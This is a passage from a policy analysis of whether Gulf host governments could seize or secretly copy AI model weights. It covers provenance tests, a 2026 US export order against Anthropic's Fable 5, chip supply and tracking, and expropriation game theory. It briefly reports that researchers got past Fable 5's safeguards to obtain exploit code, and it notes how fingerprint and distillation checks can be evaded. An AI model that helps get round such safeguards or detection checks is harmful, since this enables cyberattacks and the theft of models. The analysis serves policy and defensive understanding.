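2. It keeps 40 that the model gets wrong consistently and confidently, and on which an unrelated model rarely picks the same wrong answer.
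3. It puts those 40 questions to the suspect model. The more of the wrong answers the two share, the more likely it is that they are related.

In one example, a retrained version of the original model matched it on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model matched it on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the test identified 87.8 percent of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the unrelated ones.

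That is accurate enough for screening but not for proof. If a developer tests 200 foreign services and two of them run its model, it should expect about two correct alarms and two false ones, so each alarm has only about an even chance of being right. The models in the study were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test, and they warn against using the result as the sole basis for enforcement.

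Another test uses the order in which the model was trained on its data, which only the developer is likely to know. Models tend to remember examples from late in training better than early ones. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) check whether a suspect model shows this pattern for the developer's training order. An independently trained model would match only by chance, so they can calculate the probability of a match that strong. For all but six of the more than 40 retrained versions of open models they tested, that probability was at most about 1 in 100 million.

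They can also test a few hundred words of text without access to the model that produced it, but the developer then has to repeat the last part of its training run several times with the data reshuffled. If the run cost $1 billion, repeating the last 1 percent would cost around $10 million each time.

A court would probably find a one-in-100-million result more persuasive than Stemma's score. But a host with the weights can try to destroy the evidence. *iSeal* (2025) notes that a thief with full access can remove a fingerprint that exists only in the weights, though the method it proposes survived every attack in its tests. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports high accuracy in tracing 76 derived models, but its main version requires access to the suspect's weights, which the host would be unlikely to hand over.

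Even a conclusive match wouldn't prove that anyone had stolen weights. Some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models build on weights that Alibaba has published, according to Cisco (2026), so related models from rival companies can be legal. The suspect model may also have been distilled from the original's answers, and Stemma counts such models as related. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found it very hard to tell which model another had been distilled from unless they also had an earlier version of the distilled model.

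Developers can sometimes detect this kind of imitation when it is done through customer accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A host that runs its own copy doesn't need an account, so the developer couldn't detect its imitation this way.

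These tests could still support sanctions, because a government doesn't have to meet a court's standard of proof to sanction a company. It can combine a suspicious test result with intelligence about the host. But every test needs access to the model or at least some of the text it generates, and a security service that keeps the model to itself provides neither.

### When the supplier stops selling

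Refusing to sell gives the United States more leverage, because most countries rely on American models that run on machines they don't own. The clearest example so far began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

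Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter on June 12, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

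In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objects that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

The letter rested on a new legal basis, treating remote access to a model as an export. The Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and had published three advisory opinions to that effect, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

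On June 26 a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. This let Anthropic restore the model to a set of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

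Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks, in more than 99 percent of cases, the technique Amazon had found. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and on July 1, after 19 days, Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide. Anthropic says every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. If so, the order cut customers off from Fable 5 without keeping that ability from anyone.

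Allied politicians reacted within hours, and *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected some of their responses. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight." The British MP Al Carns complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wanted his access to Fable 5 restored. The European Commission responded that such measures must "not be discriminatory," according to The Decoder.

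Many called for Europe to build its own models, but some researchers thought it could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that unilateral control might give Washington more leverage in the short term but could push allies to depend less on American AI (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares the situation to satellite navigation, where the mere possibility that the United States might deny access to GPS led Europe to build its own system.

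A country facing an oil embargo can use its stored oil for a while. Customers of a hosted model have no such reserve, and some businesses that had built Fable 5 into their work had to stop mid-task. The only reserve that would have helped them is a copy of the weights, which, unlike oil, isn't used up.

A host government that could already decrypt and run its own copy of Fable 5 could have ignored Lutnick's letter, because no order from Washington can switch off that copy. The June directive therefore gave foreign governments a new reason to want their own copy.

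They could also lawfully use open-weight models instead. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend running these on local machines as a hedge, and CEPA, a think tank, notes that no country can suddenly ban their use. An open model may be some months behind the best closed ones, but a government that downloads one keeps its access to the next American model. Washington could deny that access to a government it caught stealing.

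## Could the host run what it took without foreign chips?

A host state with a readable copy of a model could run it for years on a single foreign server. Serving a large population would take tens of thousands of chips, and training a successor would take hundreds of thousands. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia makes advanced AI chips. Their dependence on foreign suppliers limits how widely they could use a seized model and how long they could keep up with newer ones, but does very little to stop them from using it at all.

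### How many chips does each task take?

Weights the size of Kimi K3's (1.4 terabytes) fit in the memory of one current eight-chip server. Each chip in Nvidia's DGX B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 2.3 terabytes. That leaves about 900 gigabytes for the temporary data the model stores for each conversation. The same weights would need three eight-chip servers with the older H100, which has 80 gigabytes per chip.

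One eight-chip server could in principle serve fifty people at once, giving each of them text faster than they could read it. Each chip reads about 8 terabytes a second from memory, or 64 for all eight, so the server can go through the full set of weights about 45 times a second. Each pass adds about a word to every answer in progress, though overheads would slow this down somewhat. The server draws about 14 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply.

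A small ministry team or a group of hackers needs no more hardware than that, as GPT-6.2 Astra's $50 break-in on AISI's test network suggests. So the uses that worry outsiders most also need the least hardware.

A public service needs far more chips. Suppose ten million people use the model and 2 percent of them are waiting for an answer at the busiest moment. At fifty users per server, the host needs 4,000 servers, or 32,000 chips. That is nearly as many as the Commerce Department authorized for the Gulf in November 2025. Commercial services link more chips together and serve more users with each one, so a skilled operator might need fewer. But a user who runs an agent for hours takes up far more capacity than one who asks a single question.

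Training a new frontier model takes the most computing. A Blackwell chip does very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training. Developers no longer publish how much computing their training runs use, but 5 × 10²⁷ operations is a guess for a large one. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the OpenAI data center in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 chips on a little over 200 megawatts by December 2025. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could hold about as many chips, which would need about 19 months for a run of that size. The complete one-gigawatt first phase could do it in less than four months.

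A host that seized a finished campus would have enough chips to train a frontier model, at least at first, but it would be shorter of skilled people. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, compared with nearly 70 percent in the United States, and foreign engineers can leave. Developers also run many experiments before a big training run, and these require chips and experienced researchers too.

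### What happens to a cluster without its maker?

In 2024, Meta published unusually detailed figures on chip failures. While it was training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected failures stopped the run 419 times in one 54-day period, or about once every three hours. Roughly half of these failures came from a faulty chip or its memory. If every such fault had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost 8 or 9 percent of its chips a year.

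The table applies annual loss rates of 9 percent and 18 percent to a seized cluster of 100,000 chips, assuming nobody replaces the lost chips.

| Years after the seizure | Working chips at 9% a year | Working chips at 18% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91,000 | 82,000 |
| 3 | 75,000 | 55,000 |
| 5 | 62,000 | 37,000 |
| 10 | 39,000 | 14,000 |

Even the lower rate may be too high for the first years, because some of Meta's faulty chips would have worked again after a reset. Later on, wear could push the rate up. Either way, losing chips would affect the three tasks differently. Running one copy of the model takes only eight chips, and at 9 percent a year it would take a century to get down to that number, though the building's cooling would fail long before then. A public service would shrink slowly, since a broken server affects only the users on it. Training would suffer first, because thousands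 of chips have to work in step and one failure can stop them all.

Spare parts would be a manageable problem. Fans, pumps, power supplies and cables come from many manufacturers, including Chinese ones. The chips, and the boards and switches that link them, come from Nvidia, so the host would have to strip some servers to repair others. It could also have stored spare servers in advance. Since the July 2026 export rule, approved buyers in the UAE can import chips without a license, and keeping spares would not look suspicious.

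The software on the machines would keep working without updates. The host would miss security fixes, which matter more for a service on the open internet than for a few servers on a ministry's closed network. It would also miss improvements that help newer kinds of model run well, though a host with only one seized model would have less use for those. In the first weeks, its bigger problem would be the loss of the engineers, who know the passwords, how to balance the cooling, and which of several thousand cables is faulty. Local staff could wipe the machines and reinstall publicly available software, but a large liquid-cooled cluster is hard to bring back to full speed, and some of it might sit idle for months.

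A host that had paid nothing for its chips would also have less reason than a commercial operator to replace ones that still worked. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that writing off chips and servers costs an operator about seven times as much each year as electricity. Someone else has already borne most of that cost for the host, so it could keep running old chips on cheap Gulf power long after an American company would have scrapped them.

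China is the obvious source of replacements. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, so a dozen could hold the 1.4 terabytes of weights, although engineers would first have to adapt the software that runs the model. Large numbers of chips would be hard to get. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's output of AI chips reached only 1 to 4 percent of America's in 2025 and will be 1 to 2 percent in 2026, and Chinese companies want those chips themselves. Huawei could probably keep a government's own copy running indefinitely, but it could not supply enough chips to refill a gigawatt campus.

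### Can anyone switch the chips off?

Nvidia cannot remotely disable a seized chip, according to its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025. If it could, the host might not be able to run what it took. Nvidia had a commercial reason to be emphatic, since Chinese regulators had questioned it about possible backdoors only days earlier. But no one has publicly shown that a kill switch exists, and a host or developer would be unwise to count on one.

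Nvidia also argues against building an off switch at all, because hackers or an enemy could find it and use it. It cites the Clipper chip, which the American government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a backdoor for itself. Researchers soon found flaws that let people tamper with the system. The objection is serious for chips that run hospitals and air-traffic systems, but Nvidia also has a commercial reason to raise it, since its foreign customers would rather not buy machines that Washington can turn off.

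One proposed design is offline licensing, which James Petrie described in 2024. The chip counts the work it has done, stops when its license runs out, and restarts only when it receives a new one signed by a regulator. Petrie thought a firmware update might be enough to add this to existing chips, but someone with physical access to the hardware could attack it. On a campus abroad, the update has to be installed before the seizure, because the new owner won't install it afterwards.

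Technology for locating chips is further along. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software lets customers prove which chips they have and where they are, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced it would require the software for neoclouds (companies that buy AI chips and rent them out) outside the United States. Nvidia will also keep sending people to customers' sites to check that the chips are still there.

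The company gave no starting date. The method can time how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and trusted servers, but this narrows the chip's location only to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The software relies on signed reports, which work only on the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A well-resourced adversary could also fake a location.

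Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to Legis1, and exporters would have to report signs of tampering. A later draft allows facility inspections or company statements instead of signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

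On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, but as of December 4 it hadn't. One of the other two bills, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China and so limit how many Chinese chips a Gulf state could buy.

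The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act in March. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that they could undermine trust in American chips. Industry groups had also pointed out that many data centers have no reliable internet connection, so their chips couldn't respond to a signal used to track them. The claim that tracking may be infeasible looks weaker given what Bill Foster, a physicist in Congress who cosponsors the bill, said in November. He said Nvidia's own representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing. A letter from the office of Senator Cotton, who supports the bill, concedes that "no tool is foolproof."

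Lawmakers want these measures to catch smugglers who buy chips for Malaysia and send them to China, and didn't design them for a host that seizes a data center. After a seizure in Abu Dhabi, the chips would report the same location as before, which everyone would already know, and tracking can't show who is using them. Tracking would help if the host tried to move the chips to another country, but the host could disconnect them from the network first, and the lost signal would only confirm what Washington had already guessed.

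### Fighters, airliners and car chips

States have kept complicated foreign machines running for years without the maker's help. Before its 1979 revolution, Iran received 79 F-14s, then among the world's most advanced fighters, from the United States. After the revolution, American technicians left and Washington cut off spare parts. Iran still flew the F-14 throughout its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988. It stripped some aircraft to repair others, learned to make some parts and bought more through smugglers. Even Israel sold it tires for its F-4s, another American fighter, in 1980.

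The US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, and the Pentagon then had many of them shredded to keep the parts out of Iran. Iran still had some F-14s in June 2025, when Israel released video of its strikes on two of them in Tehran. It is uncertain how many could still fly, and the war in 2026 has probably left fewer. By then they were decades behind the aircraft they would have had to fight. The embargo left Iran with a smaller, older fleet but did not eliminate it, and an embargo on chips would probably do the same to a seized cluster.

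Russia tried this with a much larger fleet. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western sanctions ended the leases on its foreign airliners and cut off parts and maintenance. Russia let its airlines re-register the aircraft domestically and keep them. More than 400 planes, worth almost $10 billion, were stuck there. Russian airlines carried about 112 million passengers in 2024, slightly more than in 2021, although many outsiders had expected the fleet to shrink quickly.

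Russian airlines kept the planes flying partly by taking parts from grounded ones and partly by evading sanctions. Reuters found that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts reached them between May 2022 and June 2023, through countries including the UAE. Newer planes were harder to keep flying. By October 2024 airlines had reportedly grounded 34 of the 66 Airbus A320neo-family jets in Russia, mostly because of engines that only Western workshops could overhaul. A seized AI cluster would consist entirely of new equipment, so these jets may be a better guide than the older planes. In June 2025 the High Court in London ordered insurers to pay the planes' owners more than $4.5 billion.

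An unsupported cluster is in some ways easier to keep running than an unsupported airliner. It has no engines to overhaul, and the host can run each chip until it breaks, because a failure loses a few answers and doesn't endanger anyone. But a ten-year-old AI chip is nearly obsolete, while an airliner built in 2015 can still do most of what a new one does.

The Dutch government fared worse when it intervened at Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and other products and is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On September 30, 2025, the government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over Nexperia's decisions because it feared that Wingtech was moving technology and production to China. An Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive soon afterwards.

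Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe, but about 70 percent of its chips went to China for packaging, the step that turns a piece of wafer into a part factories can use. On October 4 China banned exports from the Chinese plant. Carmakers had only a few weeks of stock, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut it elsewhere in North America. China began to allow exports again in November, after talks with the United States. The Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19, 50 days after issuing it. The dispute within the company continued, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept the chief executive suspended.

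The Dutch had to give way within weeks because Nexperia's customers needed a constant supply of new chips from China, whereas Russia's airlines already had their planes. A finished data center is more like the planes, since it needs water, the occasional part and electricity, which the Gulf states have plenty of. A half-built campus is closer to Nexperia because it still needs chips. If the host seized the Abu Dhabi site after the first 200 megawatts were installed, it could run what was there, but the other halls would stay empty until chip shipments resumed.

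### What if the weights go to a country with chips?

A host that can't build enough computing power at home can put the weights on a drive and send it somewhere that has enough. People already carry far more data than that across borders. In 2025, four engineers from China flew to Malaysia to train a model on Nvidia chips there, carrying 60 hard drives in their suitcases. The drives held 4.8 petabytes, which is enough space for more than 3,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.

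The objection is right about secrecy and misuse. China had an estimated 14 percent of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, which is more than enough to run a copied model for its army, its security services or a leading laboratory. These users would not depend on the Gulf's chips, and neither the need for spare parts nor tracking software would stop them. A developer that relies on the host's need for chips to protect its weights overlooks the possibility that someone other than the host might use them.

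American rules on renting chips abroad make this a little harder. The November 2026 licensing rule applies only to data centers that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). By the usual measure in the export rules, that is roughly 200 B300 chips, or about 25 of the servers described above, each of which could run its own copy of the model. The limit is therefore an obstacle to training, but it leaves plenty of room to use stolen weights. It also would not cover a Gulf company renting the same servers, because it applies only to Chinese companies.

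Nvidia now reportedly asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before it allocates chips to them. The lists identify who is renting servers, but a cloud provider doesn't normally see which model a customer loads. Confidential computing makes this problem worse, because the features that hide a developer's weights from an operator in Abu Dhabi would also hide stolen weights from an operator in Kuala Lumpur.

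Running the model abroad solves less for the host itself. The host would have taken the model to stop depending on foreigners, but would now depend on a different foreign provider, which could raise its prices, give in to American pressure or copy the model. The host's ministries would also have to send their questions out of the country, which many governments host data centers at home to avoid. A few servers at home would serve those ministries better. The lack of chips is a much bigger problem for a host that wants to offer the model to millions of people, because it would have to rent thousands of servers abroad, which would be hard to do unnoticed.

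## Does the host's bargaining power still grow once the campus is built?

The host's bargaining power still grows once the campus is built, though less than it did with oil. A host gains power over any investor that has already sunk its money into a project there, including a data center. But an AI developer has something new to offer every few months, and a host that seized the campus would lose access to later releases. This gives the host a good reason not to seize the campus openly, but a much weaker reason not to copy the weights in secret. The host can also still demand better terms through taxes, permits and the power supply.

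### Vernon's theory

Raymond Vernon, who ran a large Harvard study of multinational companies, introduced the obsolescing bargain in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that the first deal favors the company, but power shifts to the host government as the company's assets become "hostages." Before it invests, an oil company can go to another country, so the government offers good terms. Once the wells and pipelines are built, the company can't take them with it. Vernon imagined host governments asking at this stage, "What have you done for me lately?" (quoted in *The realist adjusts the sails*, Eden's 2000 review of his books). The government can then raise taxes, ask for a share of the business or take all of it.

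The first deals often heavily favored the companies. *The Evolution of Concession Agreements in Underdeveloped Countries* (Moran, 1974) gives several reasons. Only a few companies had the skills to start up a big mine or oil field, and they wanted a high reward for the risk of finding nothing. Governments might also know little about the industry or about international tax and accounting. Once the oil was flowing, the risk had passed and the terms looked like a swindle. The Saudi oil concession of 1933, granted for a small loan, is an example.

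The Gulf governments have less reason to feel cheated by their AI deals than host governments had with oil concessions. They have their own AI companies, huge investment funds and expensive lawyers, and a data center's computing capacity is known before it is built, whereas an oil company could drill and find nothing. Demand for AI could still disappoint, but both sides can see that risk when they sign.

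Vernon argued that companies regained their early advantages over the host when an industry's technology became more demanding or its efficient scale grew, according to Kobrin (1987) in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*. Kobrin gives the example of oil companies, which regained some bargaining power when production moved to deep and difficult offshore areas because governments needed their technology again. A developer that releases a better model every few months renews its advantage in the same way, but far more often.

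### Was fast-changing technology safer?

Kobrin tested the theory on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He left out oil and mining companies, and measured each side's bargaining success by how much of the subsidiary the American parent owned. As the theory predicted, the outcome depended on which side had more to offer, but Kobrin did not find the steady shift toward the host that was typical of natural resources. Hosts could gain power where the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied to the rest of the company. He concluded that where technology kept changing and production was spread across countries, the bargain would "obsolesce very slowly" and the company might even gain power over time.

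AI clearly meets the first of those conditions but fits the second less well. A factory that makes one part of a car is nearly useless without the company's other factories, but a data center with a readable model and working chips can run without the developer, at least for a while.

A third of Kobrin's observations came from Brazil and Mexico, but accounting for this changed few of his results. A bigger problem is his reliance on ownership shares. A company that kept full ownership of its subsidiary had presumably bargained well, but we can't infer from that how often governments seized such companies. Kobrin therefore gives good evidence that changing technology strengthens an investor's bargaining position, but only indirect evidence that it prevents expropriation.

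Counts of actual seizures also support this. Between 1960 and 1985, more than 300 governments held power across 79 developing countries, and 28 of them carried out 374 of the 598 acts of expropriation. (An act could cover several companies in the same industry.) Seizures became rarer after the 1970s. *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* (LDC stands for "less developed country") found that the decline continued through 1992. It expected seizures to remain rare because many governments now protected foreign investors by law and were selling state companies rather than acquiring new ones.

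The number of seizures rose again from the mid-1990s, and their timing followed swings in mineral prices. Through 2006, foreign companies were most vulnerable in natural resources, especially mining and petroleum.

This fits the idea that advanced technology protects investors but doesn't prove it, because oil differs from electronics in other ways too. Governments regard oil in the ground as the nation's property, and a jump in its price can suddenly make an old contract look absurd, but neither applies to weights. The price of a given AI task has been falling about 13-fold a year, so the host is unlikely to look at a two-year-old model and feel that it sold too cheaply.

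Power plants may be a closer comparison for the campus itself. Eden reports that Vernon, in his last book (1998), worried that foreigners rushing into Asia's big utility projects would see the obsolescing bargain replayed there. *The Obsolescing Bargain Redux*, from a Stanford research program, examines privately developed power plants in developing countries, usually with foreign investors. Investment in these plants grew dramatically in the 1990s and collapsed after the Asian financial crisis, and results varied widely for both investors and hosts.

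Like a data center, a power plant is expensive and full of machines that the host may not be able to make. But the plant often sells all its electricity to a state utility, so the government can put pressure on the owner by refusing to pay the agreed price. An AI campus can sell to customers in many countries, but it has to buy power, so the government can put pressure on its owner through the electricity supply instead.

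### When would an open seizure pay?

A simple model shows how much it matters that weights lose value quickly. Suppose cooperation is worth *b* a year to the host, counting taxes, rent, jobs and access to new models. A seizure ends all that but brings in *s* in the first year, and a share *r* of its value survives from each year to the next. The host gives next year a weight of *d* compared with this year, where *d* is less than 1. The totals are then:

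- Cooperation: b + db + d²b + … = b/(1 − d)
- Seizure: s + drs + (dr)²s + … = s/(1 − dr)

Seizing an asset brings the host *s* in the first year, and the asset keeps a fraction *r* of its value each year after that. If the only penalty is losing cooperation worth *b* a year, and the host discounts each future year by a factor *d*, it gains from the seizure when s/(1 − dr) is greater than b/(1 − d). With *d* at 0.9, cooperation is worth 10*b* in total. An oil field that keeps 97 percent of its value each year is worth about 7.9*s*, so the host gains by seizing it once *s* exceeds about 1.3*b*. Weights that keep only a thirteenth of their value each year are worth about 1.07*s*, so *s* would have to exceed about 9.3*b*.

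The table gives the smallest first-year gain that makes a seizure worthwhile. The numbers are illustrative, and the rate for chips is a guess consistent with operators replacing them every three to six years.

| What the host seizes | Value left after a year (*r*) | Patient host (*d* = 0.9) | Host that heavily discounts the future (*d* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil field | 97% | 1.3*b* | 1.0*b* |
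| Chips | 80% | 2.8*b* | 1.1*b* |
| Weights | 1/13 | 9.3*b* | 1.4*b* |

A patient host would give up ten years of cooperation for the weights only if it had an extraordinary use for them, and it would be more tempted to seize the chips.

The last column applies if the host expects the relationship to end soon. If that is the only reason it discounts the future, a *d* of 0.9 means a 10 percent chance each year that cooperation will end, and 0.3 means a 70 percent chance. The threshold for weights then falls from 9.3*b* to 1.4*b*, because a host that expects to lose its supplier soon anyway has little future cooperation to protect.

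For oil and chips, the last column understates the host's temptation to seize. The host would keep seized property after the relationship ended, so it should discount cooperation more heavily than the property. With discount factors of 0.3 for cooperation and 0.9 for the property, the threshold is still about 1.3*b* for weights, but only 0.4*b* for chips and 0.2*b* for oil.

A promise of future models therefore works only if the host believes it will get them by behaving well. Washington has made that harder to believe. The June order against Fable 5 cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and President Trump's threatened tax on data centers abroad would hit well-behaved hosts too. Each gives a host reason to lower its *d*.

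The model also leaves out what other investors would do. *Expropriation Risk and FDI in Developing Countries* (2017), published by the Bank of Canada, found that when expropriation risk was one standard deviation lower, foreign direct investment was 72 percent higher. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show how much a single seizure would raise the risk investors see. The Gulf states have more money of their own than most countries in such studies. But they are trying hard to attract foreign business, and a seizure in Abu Dhabi would worry banks and airlines as well as AI companies. If it cost the host another *b* a year in lost investment, every threshold in the table would double.

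Treaties could in principle supply some of the missing restraint. Investors face what economists call a hold-up problem, because they have to spend their money first and the host can then change the deal. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) uses this problem to explain the obsolescing bargain, and shows that an investment treaty can solve it by limiting the host's freedom to change the terms. One possible reason the paper gives for countries giving up this valuable freedom is that once a few poor countries sign, the rest may have to follow, and all of them end up worse off. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have no such treaty with the United States, so restraint depends more on the prospect of future business.

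### Copying is a different calculation

A host that copies the weights quietly doesn't give up cooperation. It goes on collecting *b* every year and loses the later years only if the developer finds out. Call the chance of that *p*. If the host is caught, it keeps its copy and this year's *b*, but loses future cooperation worth db/(1 − d). Copying therefore pays when:

s/(1 − dr) > p × db/(1 − d)

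With *d* at 0.9, the future cooperation is worth 9*b*. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, copying the weights loses the host 0.9*b* on average, and the host gains from copying once *s* exceeds about 0.84*b*. For an open seizure of the same weights to be worthwhile, it had to bring in eleven times as much.

The threshold depends heavily on the chance of detection. At 50 percent, it rises to 4.2*b*. At 1 percent, it is 0.08*b*, and the host would copy even a model it had little use for. The calculation also assumes that a developer always leaves after discovering a theft. It might stay, since leaving would mean losing a large business, and Washington might prefer to keep an ally in the Gulf. If discovery had only an even chance of ending the relationship, the 0.84*b* threshold would fall to 0.42*b*.

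However, *s* is usually smaller for a copy than for a seizure. A host that is still cooperating can already buy answers from the same model, so its own copy adds nothing for a ministry that wants help drafting letters. The copy is worth having only for things the paid service doesn't offer. The host can remove its safeguards and use it without the developer seeing the queries, and nobody in Washington can switch it off. The host could also trade it to another government. A security service looking for a hacking tool might value these things a great deal, but most other customers would not. Not every host will steal when the threshold is low, but one with a serious use for the weights won't be deterred by the prospect of losing the next version.

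The host may not even lose the next version, because it can copy that one too. If each new copy makes the previous one obsolete, stealing one every year is worthwhile when *s* exceeds 0.9*b*, which is almost the same threshold as for a single theft. But if the chance of being caught is 10 percent a year, the chance of being caught at least once in ten years is 65 percent.

### Pressure without seizure

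Vernon's theory holds up best when the host uses its leverage without seizing anything. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, note that a government can require cloud companies to work with local partners, keep data in the country, pay taxes and share knowledge. It can also more easily inspect and bargain with a company that has sunk money into the country than with one that serves it from another continent. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects, and they could presumably also tell them to put a particular project last.

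The Carnegie researchers' financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data center suggests how strong these levers are. At full capacity, the center takes in nearly $200 million a month, and in the baseline for an American site, electricity costs less than 5 percent of revenue. If similar figures hold in the Gulf, a utility that cut the power for a month would lose less than $10 million in sales and cost the data center twenty times as much.

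The government can impose large costs without cutting anyone off. In the same model, a three-month delay in opening the American data center would cost about $178 million over the center's life, while a 50 percent rise in electricity prices would cost about $221 million over twelve years. An official who holds up a permit for three months can therefore do nearly as much financial damage as that price increase, probably without breaking a contract. Phillips-Robins and colleagues caution that the individual figures depend on many contestable assumptions, but in their results delay costs far more than any other outside factor they considered.

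This kind of pressure probably also does less harm to a country's reputation than a seizure. *Expropriation Risk and FDI in Developing Countries* found that investors respond more to the risk of losing all their capital than to things that only lower their returns. A host that raises taxes on data centers might therefore keep most of its other investors. Saudi Arabia's gradual purchase of Aramco, for instance, didn't drive the American companies away.

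The host has limited room to demand more for now, mainly because most of the Abu Dhabi campus hasn't been built yet. Before the war with Iran, the UAE's advantage over the United States in the Carnegie model was worth about 3.5 percent of a data center's lifetime value, or very roughly $350 million for a 100-megawatt site. If the UAE tried to extract much more than that from the next project, Texas would become the better choice. In the model's scenario of a prolonged war, the UAE falls 7.8 percent behind the United States.

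Only 200 of the planned 5,000 megawatts are close to completion, so the government has far more to gain from getting the rest built than from demanding better terms on the nearly finished part. That difference will shrink as construction proceeds. If the obsolescing bargain does occur in Abu Dhabi, it will probably be once the last big phase is running and the investors have nothing left to withhold except chips and models.

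Investors can also recover some of their money by shipping the servers out, which oil companies could not do with their wells. IT equipment makes up about 80 percent of the capital cost of a current data center, according to Bank of America research that the Carnegie paper cites. Being able to remove it helps in a mild dispute over taxes, but in a bitter one customs officers can refuse to let it leave, which would make the servers hostages in Vernon's sense.

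A power cut at the big campus in Abu Dhabi would also hurt Emirati interests, including G42 and any ministries that rely on the models there. Pressure on an American company's separate data center, or on one company's permits, would avoid most of this harm.

A developer should worry about what the host asks for as well as how hard it pushes. A higher tax only costs money, but a government could also ask for the encryption keys to be kept in the country so that hospitals don't lose the service when a cable breaks, or for local engineers to have administrative access so that they can learn the work. Both requests sound reasonable, and a company with billions of dollars at stake may find them hard to refuse. Agreeing to either would make the weights easier to copy later, so the host could use its power over the campus to get closer to the weights without threatening a seizure.

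### An OPEC for computing?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure could gain something like the power of OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters. They write that even a single-digit percentage would probably be enough to hurt others if the host could credibly take it offline.

The Gulf's share of the world's AI computing capacity is still too small to give it that kind of bargaining power. The Carnegie paper cites an estimate that AI data centers will probably use more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. The complete five-gigawatt campus would be a little under 5 percent of that, and its first 200 megawatts would be 0.2 percent. A larger bloc of countries would also struggle, because in 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters and China had 14 percent, leaving roughly a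 tenth for everyone else.

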